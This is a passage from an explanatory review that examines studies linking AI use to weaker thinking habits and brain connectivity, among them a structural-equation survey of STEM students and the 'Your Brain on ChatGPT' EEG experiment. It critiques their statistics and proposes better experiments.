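Other differences between people can also produce a correlation. A table that Gerlich later revised in *Correction* (2025) lists education, age and occupation among the significant factors. If younger people use AI more and also score lower for unrelated reasons, age alone will account for some of the correlation.

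Such differences can be large. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who ignored the chatbot did better afterwards than people who never had one, so anyone comparing them with the chatbot's users in a survey would have wrongly attributed much of an existing gap to the chatbot. Self-selection can also hide harm. If the most capable employees in a firm are the first to adopt AI, heavy users may do better than their colleagues even if AI has made them worse at their jobs than they were before.

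### Students' habits

For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. On five-point scales, the students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits in their coursework: reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), the need to understand why something works, and critical thinking.

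The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which combines several survey questions into a score for each trait and estimates the links between traits. A link of −0.66 means that students whose AI use was one standard deviation above average reported reflection about 0.66 standard deviations below average.

| Link in the model | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Trust to AI use | 0.64 |
| AI use to reflection | −0.66 |
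| AI use to need for understanding | −0.21 |
| AI use to critical thinking | −0.41 |

Choudhuri and colleagues assumed that trust leads to use and that use weakens these habits. To estimate how trust affects critical thinking through use, one multiplies the two links:

0.64 × (−0.41) ≈ −0.26

Causation could also run the other way, with students who think less critically using AI more and coming to trust it because they use it. The links would still multiply to −0.26, so that number can't show which explanation is right. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they measured associations at a single point in time, although they also write of "effects" and propose a "cognitive debt cycle" in which use weakens habits and weaker habits lead to more use.

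They also conclude that trust was related to the three habits entirely through use. Their figures for reflection fit this poorly. On a measure that approximates the strength of a correlation and ignores its sign, the values were 0.725 for trust and use, 0.806 for use and reflection, and 0.843 for trust and reflection. If use were the only connection between trust and reflection, the last value should be about 0.725 × 0.806, or 0.58. Something else probably connects them, such as how interested students are in their courses.

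Some of the printed results also need correcting. The estimate for the need for understanding is −0.21, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34, which would fit +0.21. The paper describes this habit falling steadily from the lightest users to the heaviest, so the misprint is probably in the interval.

Students who liked technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and in the model greater use was associated with weaker habits. The model did not differ significantly between junior and senior students, or between those with more and less experience of AI. The researchers conclude that experience offers no protection, but with a sample of 299 split in half, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

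### Brain activity during essay writing

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people, mostly students, as they wrote short essays. The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to use ChatGPT, 18 to use a search engine and 18 to use no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions. Only 18 of the 54 came back for a fourth session, in which participants from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions.

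The study lasted four months because of scheduling, but each essay took 20 minutes. The ChatGPT group therefore used ChatGPT for at most an hour over the first three sessions. The rules about tools applied only to the essays, so the study didn't compare four months with a chatbot to four months without one.

Participants wore a cap with 32 electrodes. For each pair of electrodes, the researchers calculated a measure of connectivity called the dynamic directed transfer function:

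connectivity from A to B = directed transfer from A to B × coherence of A and B

The first part estimates how well the signal at A predicts the signal at B a moment later. The second measures how consistently the two signals vary together at a given frequency. High connectivity therefore means one signal helps to predict another. It does not measure the number of connections between brain cells or how well someone is thinking. Because the researchers analysed the electrodes in pairs, two signals could also appear connected when a third part of the brain was influencing both.

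The table shows how many connections were significantly stronger in one group than in the other, in three frequency bands.

| Frequency band | Stronger without tools | Stronger with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Delta (0.1–4 Hz) | 78 | 31 |
| Theta (4–8 Hz) | 65 | 29 |
| Alpha (8–12 Hz) | 79 | 42 |

With 1,024 comparisons in each band, about 51 would pass the 5% threshold by chance without a correction for multiple testing. The counts are higher than that and favour the group without tools. But nearby electrodes pick up much of the same activity, so a single chance difference between the groups could appear as dozens of connections.

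Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the original paper for not making clear which results it corrected for multiple tests, or how. They calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They point out that the paper's counts of "significant connections" only compare groups, so a group with fewer of them doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In the beta band, by their count, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without tools.

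### Why less connectivity isn't damage

Even if larger studies confirm the difference in brain activity, it won't be evidence of harm. An accountant who adds a column in her head has to hold numbers in memory and keep track of what to carry. With a calculator she does neither, so a recording of her brain would probably look different the first time she used one, before her arithmetic could have deteriorated.

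The groups were also doing different things, since people without tools had to compose and type their own sentences, while ChatGPT users could spend part of the time reading and pasting. According to The Decoder, the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't analyse brainstorming, drafting and revising separately.

In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna says that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overloaded. The paper describes the ChatGPT group's decline in connectivity by the third session as consistent with "neural efficiency", but describes lower connectivity among former ChatGPT users in the fourth session as "under-engagement".

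In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask journalists not to describe these results with words such as "dumb", "harm" or "brain damage". The paper itself also uses strong language. It has a section headed "Cognitive 'Deficiency'" and warns of "a likely decrease in learning skills".

### Quoting one's own essay

After each session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group did so correctly.

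| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The result of the first session is striking, but ChatGPT had written some of its users' sentences, so they had less reason to know them by heart. By the second session, people knew that the question was coming, and most ChatGPT users could answer it. In the third session, the difference between 12 and 16 correct answers could be due to chance (p of about 0.23 in a simple test). ChatGPT users could still remember the wording, but they seem to have paid little attention to it until they had a reason to.

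Stanković and colleagues add that remembering one sentence is a weak test of learning, and that understanding the argument matters more. They note that the researchers asked participants to summarise their main points but didn't report the results. The search-engine group also quoted about as well as the group without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that delegating to any tool builds up a "cognitive debt".

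### The fourth essay

The phrase "cognitive debt" is based largely on the fourth session, which resembles a withdrawal test because former ChatGPT users wrote without tools. Their brain connectivity was generally higher than that of the group that had never used tools in its first session, but lower than that group's later peaks.

One would expect this result from missed practice, because the former users were writing their first unaided essay of the study, while the other group's connectivity peaked on their second or third. On their first unaided essays, the former users had higher connectivity than the other group. But they already knew the procedure and were writing on a topic they had written about before, so neither comparison is fair. A fair comparison would need people who had never used ChatGPT in the study to return for a fourth unaided essay on an old topic, and the study had no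 such group.

Other participants switched in the opposite direction, writing three essays alone before using ChatGPT for the first time in the study. Their total alpha connectivity in that session was 0.823, compared with 0.547, 0.285 and 0.107 in the original ChatGPT group's three sessions. Connectivity can therefore be high during ChatGPT use, perhaps because the tool was new to these participants in this task or because they were comparing its suggestions with their own earlier essay.

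The quality of the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote unaided would be better evidence of their ability than the brain recordings. Kosmyna and colleagues report that human teachers and an AI judge both scored these essays highly, although the essays reused some phrases typical of the earlier essays written with ChatGPT. Familiar topics may have helped, and too few people took part for the scores to rule out a loss of ability, but the high scores make it hard to say that the fourth session demonstrated one.

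### Whom and what to test next

These studies are more useful for choosing experiments than for determining how AI affects people. Lee and colleagues collected tasks that few laboratories would have thought of. A teacher noticed that an AI-generated picture about hand washing had no soap dispensers, so she asked for a new picture. A social care worker considered whether the AI's advice would be affordable in a real care setting. Researchers could plant errors in tasks like these to test whether people catch mistakes in work they know, which they can't test with the bat-and-ball puzzle.

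The workers' reasons for not thinking critically also suggest different remedies. Some didn't realise they needed to check, some lacked time or didn't see checking as their job, and some didn't know the subject well enough to improve the answer. A warning might help the first group and more time might help the second, but neither would do much for the third. If an experiment gave everyone the same warning, the average effect could be small because the warning helped only some of them.

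Some of the longer studies suggest that people keep the skills they still practise and lose the ones they hand over to AI. Since workers who use AI shift from doing tasks to checking its output, researchers could test this by measuring how well they write and review drafts without AI, before and after several months of using it, instead of asking whether "critical thinking" has declined.

In Choudhuri and colleagues' results, students who were confident with technology reported the most AI use and, through it, weaker habits. Researchers might otherwise overlook these students, and teachers may assume they will manage AI well. An experiment could randomly assign both confident and cautious students to work with or without AI for a term, then test them all without it. If confident students differ only in choosing AI more often, they should lose or gain about as much as cautious students when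 both have to use it the same amount. If they also check it less, they should do worse than cautious students.
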